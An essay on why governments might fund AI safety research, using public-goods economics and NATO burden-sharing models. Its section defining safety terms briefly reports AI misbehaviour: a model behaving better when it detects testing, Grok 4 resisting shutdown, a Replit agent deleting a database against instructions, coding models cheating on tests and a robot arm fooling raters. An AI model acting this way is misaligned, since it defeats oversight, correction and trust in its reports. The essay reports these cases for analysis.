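# AI safety research that also serves military reliability and economic advantage

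## Why a government might pay for AI safety research, and what it gets back

AI safety research is technical work on keeping AI systems from doing harm through ordinary error, misuse, or the pursuit of goals that nobody intended. AI companies, universities, charities and government institutes do this work. It covers everyday faults, such as a customer-service program that refunds the wrong amount, as well as a possible catastrophe in which people lose control of very capable systems and a large share of humanity dies.

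A government can have two reasons to pay for AI safety research. The first is protection from an AI catastrophe, which would reach every country. But research that makes one less likely also protects countries that spent nothing, which weakens each government's reason to pay. The second is that the research may give the paying country reliable weapons, software its civil servants can trust, and companies that sell more. Some old ideas from economics help answer whether the second reason can make up for the weakness of the first.

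### Public goods and free riding

If Bob pays for a streetlight outside his house, his neighbour Sally can see by it too. Bob has no practical way to stop her, and her use leaves no less light for him. Economists call something with both properties a public good. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, which also uses a shared radio station to work through the arithmetic of who pays.

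The same figures apply to the lamp. It costs 150 and is worth 100 to each neighbour, so together they value it at 200 and should buy it. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. But if Bob pays alone, he loses 50 while Sally gains 100 for nothing. Bob does better by keeping his money whether or not Sally pays, and the same is true for Sally, so neither buys the lamp. Leaving the bill to someone else is called free riding. Free riding can also mean failing to hold back when everyone would gain from restraint, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* illustrates with pollution. A country free rides in the first way when it leaves others to fund AI safety research, and in the second when it lets its AI companies race while others slow down.

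A lower risk of AI catastrophe is a global public good, because every country benefits whether or not it helped pay for the research. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, add that the knowledge behind it also tends to spread. A company can hold back a new technique for a while, but AI researchers often post papers and code openly, and advances in one place end up shaping practice elsewhere. The research still depends on computing power, money and specialist staff, which are scarce and which somebody has to provide.

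The United States has about 330 million of the world's roughly eight billion people. If a research project protects everyone equally, a US government that counts only benefits to Americans will count about 4 percent of the total benefit but pay the whole cost. It will therefore stop spending well before the point that would be best for the world as a whole. Shulman and Thornley still argue, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, that many precautions are worth their cost for the American lives saved alone, though others would be worth buying only for a coalition of countries.

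Companies also have weaker reasons to invest in safety where the harm falls on third parties, arrives late or is hard to trace, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes the same pattern in preparations for an AI emergency, where everyone benefits but the costs fall on whoever slows down or pays to keep capacity on standby.

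### When the payer gets something extra

Now suppose the lamp also lights Bob's front steps, which is worth another 60 to him. His total benefit is 160 against a cost of 150, so he buys the lamp whatever Sally does, and she gets her light free.

AI safety research is a joint product, meaning one activity that yields two or more benefits at once. It benefits both the country that funds it and the rest of the world. Economists have a formal model of joint products and have applied it to the defence budgets of NATO members. Blomquist and colleagues discuss a related idea, the economist Mancur Olson's "privileged group", which they use for actors with enough resources and enough at stake to supply a public good regardless of what others do. They think great powers might be such actors in AI safety. They also warn that powers acting alone could fuel a race with one another and undo some of the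 good.

Advocates of public spending have three national benefits in mind. The most explicit is dependable defence systems. In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which lists research on interpretability, control and robustness under the heading "Accelerate AI Innovation". *Noteworthy* (2025), published by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reprints this passage with staff comments. The plan argues that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict and the model hard for armed forces to use. It therefore proposes a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder. The passage justifies this research entirely by its uses at home and does not appeal to the safety of other countries.

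CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) makes the military case for this research. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot missile battery's software let through an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. Engineers could trace such faults through explicit rules in the code, but they cannot do that with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on as many as trillions of numbers set during training. Until recently AI models were too weak for the most valuable military jobs, so their unpredictability mattered less. As the models improve, CNAS expects trust to become the limit on their use. That forecast is plausible, but the Pentagon wrote in its January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If it acts on that view, it may field systems before it pays for the research, or may never pay for it.

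The second benefit is more reliable government software. The Action Plan would give access to a leading language model to every federal employee whose work could be helped by one. Any mistakes the models made in that work would be the government's. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) mentions a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. The plan lists government adoption and safety research separately, so the link between them is an inference, though an easy one.

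The third is commercial leadership. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on research priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes worries about reliability and security as now among the main things holding back the use of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. If so, a country that solves these problems would sell more and adopt faster. Rabanser and colleagues cite a survey by the AI company Anthropic of over 80,000 people, who named unreliability more often than any other concern. But they also point out that AI coding assistants spread widely despite being imperfectly reliable, because programmers check the output before using it. The commercial return on reliability should therefore be largest where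 nobody checks the output.

This third benefit could mean being better off or being ahead of rivals. Casper and colleagues also argue that rivals can share certain safety research without losing much competitive advantage, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. If so, that research can't give anyone much of a lead, and the two claims are consistent only if a country can be better off without being ahead. Both manufacturers benefit when passengers trust aeroplanes, and a country whose firms can safely hand work to AI agents grows richer even if its rivals do the same. But a government that wants to be ahead has a reason to keep its results secret, which would protect the national benefit while reducing the global one. Blomquist and colleagues consider this temptation real, especially since some safety techniques also make models more capable.

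### Six terms, and what they look like in practice

"Safety research" covers work with quite different buyers, so the distinctions matter.

Reliability is how consistently a system does its job under the conditions of its use. An AI assistant from the software company Replit, for example, was unreliable when it deleted a live database against explicit instructions. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tried to measure reliability separately from ability. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks, with five attempts at each task. If a model succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Five successes score 1, and so do five failures, because a user can plan around consistent failure. Three successes score 0.04. Across these releases, accuracy improved much faster than overall reliability, which rose moderately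 on simulated customer service and barely at all on general research tasks. Averages can also hide the failures that matter most. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures of AI agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic.

Robustness is reliability that holds when conditions change or an adversary interferes. A robust agent treats "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as the same request. The Princeton group measured this by dividing a model's accuracy on reworded instructions by its accuracy on the originals. Most models performed well even when the researchers made the models' software tools fail at random, but many did worse when they reworded the instructions. The group did not test the threat an army would worry about most, which is deliberate attacks, such as instructions hidden in a web page that hijack an agent reading it.

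Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour, often by studying what happens inside it. CNAS gives a good example of why this is useful. In some tests for bad behaviour, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be under test, compared with less than 10 percent for the previous model. When Anthropic researchers suppressed the internal features associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more. Its good conduct had depended partly on noticing the test, so someone who read only its answers could easily have overestimated how well it behaves.

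A system is controllable if authorised people can direct, correct or stop it. CNAS gives the example of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in July 2025. The model showed a strong tendency to ignore instructions and resist shutdown.

A system is misaligned when it pursues an objective other than the one its makers intended. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to run through obstacle courses and reach a coin, which was always at the right end. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right edge. It had learned to go right, and nothing in its training had distinguished that from getting the coin.

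Misalignment differs from unreliability in ways that matter to anyone funding a fix. More skill helps an unreliable system but makes a misaligned one better at pursuing the wrong goal. A misaligned system can also pass every test in which the wrong goal and the right goal lead to the same actions. Its errors accumulate in one direction, whereas random errors would partly cancel out. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can score well on all of their reliability measures and still pursue goals that its user does not share.

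Superhuman alignment is the problem of giving intended goals to systems whose work people can no longer check unaided. An early experiment with a robot arm shows a simple version of the problem. People watched the arm through a camera and rated its attempts to grasp an object, and the arm learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it seemed to have a grip. They could have caught this by looking from another angle, but a long proof or a million lines of code can't be checked so easily. Leading AI companies already use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, including in safety tests, and Casper and colleagues warn that the people in charge may struggle to verify the supervision itself.

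### Enough money, the right research, and money that changes something

Bob paid for his lamp, so the street got some light, but it may not have got enough. Similarly, the national benefits of AI safety research may not lead governments to spend as much as the global risk calls for. Bob also chose where to put the lamp. He put it by his own steps, so the dangerous corner at the end of the road may still be dark. A state could likewise spend generously on safety but buy mostly the research that serves its army and its exporters. Such a shift in what gets funded is called a skew, and a larger budget does not correct it.

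A defence ministry can see fairly soon whether a targeting system fails less often. It will find it much harder to tell whether a project has reduced the chance that a future system, more capable than its overseers, will deceive them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar distinction within industry, between small refinements of existing methods and exploratory research. Exploratory research costs a lot up front and produces knowledge that competitors can use without paying, so companies probably do too little of it. Many experts doubt that refinements will be enough as systems grow more capable.

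The skew need not be severe, though. CNAS notes that many of the tools that detect enemy tampering with a model also detect misalignment. Armies have good reason to want tools that detect tampering. A coding model that cheats on its tests annoys customers today and is an early case of a problem people worry about in later systems. How much the two kinds of research overlap is a factual question, and the answer varies by line of work.

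State funding adds to safety research only if it produces work that would not have happened otherwise, a condition known as additionality. Finance ministries can more easily justify funding a safety technique that is valuable to the companies that sell AI, but those companies are also more likely to be paying for it already. Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) had this in mind when he welcomed the Action Plan's research programme but asked that it include subjects industry neglects, such as how AI agents behave when they interact with one another. Even in those subjects, if few people can do the work, a new grant may only draw them away from other safety projects.

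## The economic model, and what NATO defence budgets taught

In 1964 the United States spent 9.0 percent of its national product on defence. Denmark spent 3.3 percent and Luxembourg 1.7, although both were also in NATO and much nearer to the Soviet army. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, tried to explain the difference by national interest, whereas some people attributed it to American moral superiority. Their prediction fitted NATO's budgets until the mid-1960s but not afterwards, and economists developed the joint-product model to explain the change.

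### Why large allies paid more

Olson and Zeckhauser treated the alliance's defence as a pure public good. A threat of retaliation that deters a Soviet attack on France also protects Belgium at almost no extra cost, and NATO can't easily exclude Belgium from that protection. Each government takes its allies' spending as given and buys defence until another unit would cost more than it is worth to that government.

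Their illustration has two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Without an alliance, Big Atlantis would buy ten divisions and Little Atlantis would buy four. Once they are allies, Big Atlantis's ten divisions protect both. Little Atlantis then has more protection than it was willing to pay for, so it disbands its army. Big Atlantis still wants ten divisions and pays for all of them.

Real allies don't go that far. Free protection works like extra income, and a country usually spends some of any extra income on defence. But the larger ally still carries a disproportionate share of the burden. Suppose Big Atlantis has twice as many people as Little Atlantis, with the same incomes, and spends twice as much on defence. One more division is still worth twice as much to Big Atlantis, so it will want to buy more, or Little Atlantis will want to buy less.

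The alliance as a whole also buys too little defence. Each country stops when the next division is no longer worth the cost to itself, although the allies together might value it at well above that cost. Olson and Zeckhauser thought this explained why NATO kept missing its own targets for troops. The one exception they allowed to the lopsided burden was all-out war, in which a country may put everything it can spare into defence whatever its allies do. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American strength grew.

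To test the model, they ranked 14 NATO members by the size of their economies and by the share of output they spent on defence. The correlation between the rankings was 0.49, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. That was statistically significant, but Portugal fitted badly because it had the second-smallest economy and the second-heaviest defence burden, at 7.7 percent. Without Portugal, the correlation in the same figures rises to about 0.73.

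Olson and Zeckhauser illustrated what the model had left out with Portugal, which was fighting an independence movement in Angola, then its colony. Portugal was paying for troops to hold Angola, which was no concern of NATO, but those troops also added to the alliance's strength. Where armies bring national benefits like this, they wrote, countries will maintain larger forces and share the burden less unevenly. They also concluded that allies who distrust one another may have larger but less well coordinated forces, because each keeps some troops in case of a quarrel.

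The 1964 correlation is weaker evidence of free riding than it looks, because large countries might spend a larger share of their income on defence even without allies. Oneal and Whatley (1996), in *The effect of alliance membership on national defense burdens, 1953--88*, noted that researchers had rarely checked whether the pattern also held among countries outside alliances.

The theory doesn't require an alliance. Olson and Zeckhauser (1967), in *Collective Goods, Comparative Advantage, and Alliance Efficiency*, pointed out that when two countries have a common enemy, anything one does to weaken it helps the other, even if they have no treaty and dislike each other. Likewise, the United States and China would each benefit from the other's research on preventing an AI catastrophe.

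### The pattern disappears after 1966

Sandler and Shimizu review the later tests in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*. Sandler and Forbes found that larger economies bore heavier burdens from 1960 to 1966, but after that only in 1973. Khanna and Sandler extended the test to 1992 and found no significant correlation between economic size and burden after 1966. Sandler and Murdoch found none in any year from 1988 to 1999. Oneal and Elrod used a different method and found that economic size explained no significant part of the differences in burden after 1968.

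Economists responded by dropping the assumption that defence is a single good that all allies share. Sandler and Cauley (1975), in *On the Economic Theory of Alliances*, argued that some defence is an impure public good, which allies have to divide or can withhold from one another. Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, distinguish defence that allies share fully from defence that they share partly or not at all. American nuclear missiles can deter an attack on any number of allies at once, but a tank brigade can't be in two places. It covers a longer frontier more thinly, and the country that owns it can call it back. Its soldiers may also help after a flood at home, which benefits only their own country. A defence budget therefore buys several products together, and allies can free ride only on the shared ones.

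A change in NATO's strategy seemed to explain the timing. In the 1950s and much of the 1960s, the alliance relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation. It then adopted flexible response, under which it would meet an attack with conventional forces and escalate in steps. The European members now needed troops ready to fight on their own soil, and those troops protected their own countries more than they protected distant allies. On the joint-product account, free riding declined because more of each country's spending now benefited that country.

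Sandler and his co-authors tested this account by comparing each member's payments with its benefits. They estimated a country's share of the benefits by averaging its shares of NATO's output, population and exposed borders. Payments matched benefits more closely in 1975 than in 1960. Later tests found a significant mismatch only in 1985, during the American arms build-up under President Reagan, and none in 1965, 1970, 1975, 1980 or any year of the 1990s.

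These results are weaker than they seem. The equal weighting of the three shares was a guess, because nobody knows how much each government cares about each one. The test also found no mismatch in 1965, when the nuclear strategy was still in force and the theory predicts one. With so few countries, the test probably can't detect much. Sources also differ on when the strategy changed. Sandler and Shimizu put it in 1967, and Cornes and Sandler in 1973. It is well established that the link between size and burden disappeared, but less well established why.

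Sandler and Shimizu found that members' burdens no longer matched their benefits after 2002, and that in 2010 richer members again carried significantly heavier burdens. When they added peacekeeping and foreign aid to defence spending, the same pattern appeared from 2004. They point to several causes, including wars far from NATO territory, whose benefits reach every member, and new members more worried about security at home. The United States also spent far more on military research, at $79 billion in 2009, compared with 3.7 billion euros in France and 1.1 billion in Germany. The shift after 2002 fits the joint-product model too, but the alliance grew from 16 members to 28 in a decade, which gave it many other reasons to behave differently.

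### When will a state pay alone?

The basic idea fits in one line. A state will pay for a project by itself if

sG + N ≥ c

where c is the cost and G is the global benefit, added up over all countries. The state's share of that benefit is s, and N is the national benefit, which it alone receives. Bob's lamp passed this test because his half of G and the light on his steps together came to more than c.

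Suppose a state receives a fifth of any global benefit and is considering research projects that each cost 1. The numbers below are invented.

| Project | G | N | Benefit to the state (0.2G + N) | Does the state pay? | Net gain to the world (G + N − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability work | 2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | Yes | 1.9 |
| Superhuman alignment | 4 | 0 | 0.8 | No | 3 |
| Superhuman alignment, helped by the reliability work | 6 | 0 | 1.2 | Yes | 5 |

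The state funds reliability work and declines to fund superhuman alignment research, although alignment would do the world more good. This is the skew described in the previous section. The state takes catastrophe into account, but it counts only its own share of the global benefit G, which is a fifth, while it counts all of the national benefit. A project with a national benefit of 0.9 therefore passes if its global benefit is at least 0.5, whereas a project with no national benefit needs a global benefit of at least 5.

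The result depends heavily on s. A value of one fifth is plausible for the United States if the benefit is proportional to income, since the country produces roughly a quarter of the world's output. If the benefit is proportional to population, the US share is about 4 percent, and even the reliability work falls just short, at 0.98. A small country will pay only when the national benefit covers nearly the whole cost.

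If five states of this kind cooperated, they could split the cost of the alignment project, and each would pay 0.2 and receive 0.8. But each would still be tempted to free ride.

Our state would also be tempted to free ride on the reliability work. If another country is about to produce the same global benefit, our state will receive its 0.4 anyway. Its own project would then add only the national benefit of 0.9 at a cost of 1, so it would wait. National benefits fully remove the incentive to free ride only when they cover the whole cost.

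Suppose another project, such as a tool that checks whether an AI agent has filled a customer's order correctly, has a global benefit of 0.5 and a national benefit of 1.2. The state's benefit is 1.3, the same as for the reliability work. But companies would build this tool without help, because they can sell it. If the state pays, the companies save 1 and the world gets the same tool it would have had anyway, so the state's additionality is zero. To avoid this mistake, a ministry has to count only the benefits its money causes. Here G and N are both zero, so the project isn't worth funding.

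The ministry usually won't know what companies would have done. Suppose it thinks they might do the reliability work themselves, and it doesn't count their savings as a benefit. If the chance that they would do the work exceeds about 23 percent, the expected benefit falls below 1 and the ministry should not fund it. A high national benefit can therefore count against a project if it comes from sales that companies could make for themselves.

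The last row of the table shows how paying for national benefits might help with the harder problem. Suppose the reliability work produces better ways of finding faults in AI systems, and these let alignment researchers learn more from each experiment. This raises the global benefit of the alignment project from 4 to 6. The state's share is now 1.2, so it funds both projects, though it would not have funded alignment without the reliability work. If that work had raised the global benefit only to 4.9, the state would still have declined to fund alignment.

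NATO defence spending is a rough parallel to skew. George and Sandler (2024), in *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels*, divided members' defence spending from 1991 to 2022 into four types and asked how each responded to what allies spent. They found the most free riding on equipment, followed by operations and maintenance, then personnel, and the least on infrastructure. An ally's warplanes can defend a neighbour, but its barracks and runways are a poor substitute for the neighbour's own. So governments relied on allies most for what allies could most easily supply. Free riding on equipment fell after Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

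### When one country's spending raises another's

In the worked example, one project made another more productive. Cornes and Sandler instead studied how much a country wants to spend when others spend more. They prefer "easy riding" to "free riding" because most countries pay something, just less than they should.

In their model each unit a buyer purchases produces β units of a private benefit and γ units of a shared one. The buyer keeps purchasing until the price of a unit equals

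β × (value of a little more private benefit) + γ × (value of a little more shared benefit)

When other countries spend more, the shared benefit grows, and a little more of it is usually worth less to the buyer. The second term falls and the buyer cuts back, which is ordinary free riding. But a larger shared benefit may also make the private benefit more valuable, in which case economists call the two complements. If that effect is strong and β is large compared with γ, the first term rises by more than the second falls, and the buyer spends more in response.

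Under NATO's strategy of flexible response, conventional troops were supposed to be more useful with a nuclear arsenal behind them, and the nuclear threat more credible if the troops could hold out long enough that NATO didn't have to use nuclear weapons at once. More American spending on missiles could therefore give West Germany a reason to buy more tanks.

Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose foreign research made the most capable systems much less likely to escape control, and governments then allowed them to run hospitals and power grids. Companies that built dependable systems would have a larger market, and their government would have more reason to pay for reliability research that also made the world safer. But the theory also allows the opposite result, because foreign research might give those companies the reliable tools for free, and their government would then have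 less reason to pay.

Cornes and Sandler also showed that a larger group need not free ride more, as economists had generally assumed. They measured easy riding by dividing the amount countries actually buy by the amount that would be best for all of them, so a higher ratio means less easy riding. With strong complements, this ratio can rise as members join. They also found that two countries with identical incomes and tastes can settle into one paying for most of the shared good, so two equal AI powers wouldn't necessarily share the cost of safety equally.

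Murdoch and Sandler (1982), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of NATO*, added complements to the joint-product model and estimated defence spending for 12 allies. In a later study of nine allies, they found that members responded more positively to one another's spending after flexible response took hold, as the theory predicts. But a more positive response can still mean that members cut their spending when others raised theirs, only by less than before. George and Sandler (2018), in *Demand for military spending in NATO, 1968–2015*, found that free riding was prevalent throughout that period, most of which came after the change in strategy.

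In *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending*, Kuokštytė and Kuokštis estimated free riding among 27 members with data up to 2021. Unlike earlier studies of this kind, theirs allowed for how slowly defence budgets change. If all of a country's allies permanently raise their spending by 1 percent, the country cuts its own by between 0.21 and 0.31 percent over 15 years. The immediate cut is only about 0.016 percent in the data from 1975 onwards.

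This effect is tiny in money terms. If a country spends 2 and its allies together spend 100, it eventually cuts about 0.005 when they add 1. In Cornes and Sandler's version of the pure public-good model, without income effects, it would cut the full 1. Free riding in NATO is real, but far less severe than the simplest theory implies. The joint-product model could explain the difference, but so could American pressure, habit or a sense of obligation.

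Krüger and Neugart (2026), in *Contributing to the global public good*, used the seizure of Crimea as something closer to an experiment. They compared NATO members with synthetic controls, which are weighted mixes of other countries chosen to resemble each member before the seizure. Members bordering Russia or Ukraine raised their defence spending more than their controls did. The other members didn't cut their own budgets in response, though they could have relied on this increase if defence were purely a shared good. They may also have felt more threatened after the seizure, which would hide some free riding.

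By 2026 the old ranking had partly changed. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) reports that European members and Canada raised core defence spending by nearly 20 percent in 2025. Five members expect to spend 3.5 percent of their output on core defence in 2026, well before the 2035 deadline. News.at's *Fünf NATO-Mitgliedstaaten erreichen 2026 Fünf-Prozent-Ziel* (2026) lists the five as Estonia, Greece, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. Four of them border Russia, and none is among the alliance's largest economies. According to the Atlantic Council's *NATO defense spending tracker* (2025), Norway now spends more per person on defence than the United States.

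These countries are not simply acting alone, because NATO's members agreed on the new targets together in 2025. But the countries that have moved fastest are mostly those with the most to lose from an invasion. An AI catastrophe has no front line, so there may be no country that, like Estonia, pays early because it would be hit first.

### What the model leaves out

One NATO member's tanks rarely harm another member, but dependable AI weapons could harm a rival, so part of the national benefit may be another country's loss. If a rival lost 0.9 from our state's reliability work, the net gain to the world would fall from 1.9 to 1. It would fall further if the rival responded by rushing its own systems into service, the race Blomquist and colleagues warn about. Research that makes AI dependable enough to use more widely could also increase some of the risks it was meant to reduce.

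Olson and Zeckhauser assumed that governments don't bargain over their contributions. They thought this reasonable for NATO, because an American threat to stop defending Europe would have hurt America too. They expected small countries to have the advantage where bargaining did occur, because those countries had less to lose by holding back. A few large AI powers might behave differently. One could delay its own research to get another to pay for it, or offer to match what the other spends.

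The funding condition also assumes unlimited money, because every project that passes is funded. Suppose instead that the ministry has a fixed budget of 1 a year. In the first year it buys the reliability work, which makes alignment worth 1.2 to it. In the second year it chooses another reliability project, worth 1.3, over alignment. Alignment passes the test every year but never gets funded. If the ministry used to fund some alignment research and moves those grants to reliability, the national benefit has made the skew worse.

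G is the hardest number to estimate. For alignment research, a ministry has to guess the chance of a catastrophe, how far the research would reduce that chance, and how much would be lost. If one of those guesses is wrong by a factor of ten, the alignment project that looked worth 0.8 to the state could be worth 0.08 or 8.

Officials may respond by giving less weight to benefits they can't measure. If they halve every G, the reliability work is still worth 1.1 to the state, so it goes ahead. The alignment project is then worth only 0.6, even with the help that raised its global benefit to 6, so the state turns it down.

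## Does a large US research programme pay for itself on national benefits alone?

Officials who distrust every estimate of catastrophic risk can still ask whether a safety research programme would pay for itself through fewer ordinary accidents and wider use of AI alone. If it would, the United States has a reason to fund the work even if its government dismisses the risk of an AI takeover and no other country contributes.

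In March 2026 the American research organisation RAND published *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*, which applies break-even analysis to a large US research programme under a range of assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. Break-even analysis starts from a programme's cost and calculates how large the benefits would have to be to cover it. Unlike ordinary cost-benefit analysis, it doesn't require an estimate of the actual benefits, so it suits a subject with little data. A policymaker who can't say how many AI accidents will happen may still be able to judge whether the programme could plausibly prevent enough of them to break even.

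### How many accidents would the research have to prevent?

The sum below uses illustrative figures, not RAND's, to show how the method works. Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and its results reduce accidents for ten years. A software failure in 2024 suggests what a bad accident might cost. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed its customers' Windows computers, and staff had to repair the machines by hand. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Brian Jackson (2026) cites estimates that the failure cost US firms more than $5 billion, and about $13 billion worldwide. AI didn't cause that failure, but a faulty AI agent could spread damage from one firm to its customers in much the same way.

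If AI causes one accident of this size every year, US firms lose $50 billion over the decade. The programme breaks even when

share of losses prevented × $50 billion = $10 billion

so it has to prevent 20 percent of the losses. The answer changes quickly with the number of accidents. It also depends on the programme's additionality, since companies might have done some of the work anyway.

| Accidents of this size | US losses over ten years | Share the research must prevent | Share if companies would have achieved half of it anyway |
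|---|---|---|---|
| Two a year | $100 billion | 10% | 20% |
| One a year | $50 billion | 20% | 40% |
| One every two years | $25 billion | 40% | 80% |
| One every five years | $10 billion | 100% | Cannot break even |

Research also takes time, and if the results reach users only after five years, half the decade's losses will already have happened. With one accident a year, the required share then rises from 20 to 40 percent. If companies would also have achieved half of the reduction without the programme, it rises to 80 percent, which no research programme could promise. The calculation also omits what companies would have to pay to install whatever the researchers invent.

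Accidents up to mid-2026 match the bottom rows of the table better than the top rows. Jackson mentions outages at Amazon after AI-assisted code changes and an AI coding agent that deleted a company's database in nine seconds. But he considers the costs so far relatively modest, and most of them fell on the organisations that made the mistakes.

He expects worse because of an argument by the sociologist Charles Perrow. In a complicated system, two small failures can combine in a way no designer foresaw, such as a fault that starts a fire and another that silences the alarm. If the parts also depend closely on one another and everything happens fast, the damage spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow called the results "normal accidents", because such systems will produce them however careful their operators are. AI agents act quickly, and companies are connecting them to systems that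 were already complicated. This is a good reason to expect more accidents, but a ministry can't use it to choose a row of the table.

Ordinary accidents are an easier case for a national government than catastrophe. In the CrowdStrike outage, US firms bore nearly two fifths of the worldwide cost, far more than the country's share of the world's population. But with one accident a year, the research must still prevent 20 percent of losses for the United States to break even, compared with about 8 percent for the world. A programme that prevented 15 percent would therefore be worth funding on global benefits but not on US benefits alone.

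Fewer accidents are only part of the possible return. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* cites a poll in which 32 percent of Americans said they trust AI, and argues that low trust will slow valuable uses. The US economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year. If more dependable AI raised that by about 0.0033 percent for ten years, the country would gain $10 billion and the programme would break even without preventing a single accident. Such a small gain seems achievable, but statisticians could not detect it in national accounts, so the government might never know whether the investment was worthwhile. People may also be right to distrust a system, in which case using it more would add to the losses in the table.

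Shulman and Thornley add catastrophe back into the calculation but count only American lives. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million. Even at $10 million per death, the same programme breaks even if it cuts about three in a million from the chance of a catastrophe that kills every American. The required reduction is very small, but officials can't easily check whether a grant has achieved it.

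### Can a country win by having fewer accidents?

A break-even calculation tests whether a country ends up better off. Jackson makes the bolder claim that the country could end up ahead of its rivals.

Jackson describes competition over AI as a pentathlon. Countries race to develop artificial general intelligence, spread AI through their economies, supply the AI systems the rest of the world uses, and gain military and intelligence power from the technology. They also try to avoid undercutting one another on safety so far that a large disaster follows. Much of the policy debate treats this competition as a sprint to the most advanced AI. Jackson instead borrows from Jeffrey Ding, who argues in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* that the spread of AI through the economy is more like a marathon. Jackson adds that the runners carry weights, which are the costs of accidents,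 misuse and social disruption. The country with the largest benefits after those costs does best over time.

Jackson sets aside both extinction and limitless abundance, and works with four futures in between. All four assume large benefits from AI.

- In the mildest, accidents are mostly small and local, and the benefits far exceed the costs.
- In the next, accidents are larger or more frequent and sometimes spread, so that only a small net benefit remains.
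- In the third, frequent large accidents spread through whole industries and perhaps across borders, and AI does slightly more harm than good.
- In the worst, damage falls just short of a global catastrophe, and a country that can't protect itself may not survive.

Jackson's main example concerns the two middle futures. One country develops advanced AI first, and a runner-up gets it later but has accident costs 5 percent lower. He chose the 5 percent as an illustration and did not estimate it. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and the runner-up starts a year late. If accidents cost the leader 95 a year, it keeps 5. Accidents cost the runner-up 90.25, so it keeps 9.75. The runner-up starts 5 behind but gains 4.75 a year on the leader, so it overtakes the leader a little more than a year after starting.

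If accidents cost the leader 103, it loses 3 every year while the runner-up gains just over 2, so the leader would have done better to come second. Jackson notes, though, that the leader's accidents might also harm the runner-up before it has any benefits of its own, so the runner-up could start the marathon with a net loss.

The argument is much weaker if AI is mostly beneficial:

| Leader's yearly accident costs | Leader's net benefit | Runner-up's net benefit | Years for the runner-up to overtake |
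|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 9.75 | About 1 |
| 80 | 20 | 24 | 5 |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 20 |
| 20 | 80 | 81 | 80 |

An 80-year wait is not a practical strategy. Even the shorter waits assume that the leader learns nothing from its own accidents and that its lead doesn't grow. If it uses its AI to build better AI, its one-year lead may become two or three. But the leader also has development costs to recover, which a country that never joined the race does not. Jackson puts American investment in advanced AI at hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

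The same 5 percent reduction in accident costs can also look like a bargain or a waste of money to a finance ministry, depending on how large those costs are. If AI accidents cost the United States $5 billion a year, the reduction saves $250 million a year, and a $10 billion programme takes 40 years to pay for itself. If AI brings the country $1 trillion a year and accidents cost $950 billion, the programme pays for itself in under three months. Jackson's case for resilience is therefore best understood as a case for insurance against a future in which AI goes rather badly.

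One major accident might do more harm than all the small ones combined. In June 2023 Jason Matheny, who led RAND, warned the US House science committee that a major AI accident in the United States could make the country lose its lead, much as nuclear accidents set back public acceptance of nuclear power. On this view, most of the loss would come from the reaction to the accident. For example, if Congress banned AI from hospitals after one terrible failure, Americans would lose the benefits of the systems that worked.

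The same break-even test applies to the warning. A $10 billion programme that lowers the chance of such an accident by one percentage point breaks even if losing the lead would cost the country $1 trillion, or about 3 percent of one year's output. A loss that large is plausible, given how much investment depends on the technology. But the nuclear comparison only partly supports Matheny. American utilities were already cancelling reactors because of high costs and weak demand before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. France kept building reactors afterwards, which suggests that an accident can hurt the country where it happens more than its competitors.

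### Better research or more careful use?

Much of what Jackson recommends isn't research. He wants firms to limit what their AI agents can reach, record what each agent does, and keep a way of working without them. He also wants local governments to practise for AI emergencies. In one of his examples, an agent orders a part thousands of times when the firm wanted it once. Any competent programmer could write a cap on orders per hour, which would contain the damage whatever had gone wrong inside the model.

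A research programme should get credit only for preventing losses that cheap precautions would not. If careful deployment cut American losses from $5 billion a year to $3 billion, the $10 billion programme would have to prevent a third of the remaining losses to break even, instead of a fifth of the original $5 billion. Jackson's costs also include crime, job losses and unrest, which a more reliable model does little to reduce, so the break-even calculation should leave them out unless the research addresses them.

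Perrow's theory helps the case for research by giving a reason to expect many accidents, but it also implies that extra safety devices can create new and unexpected interactions. His remedy would be to give systems more slack and connect their parts less tightly, so that people have time to notice a fault and isolate it.

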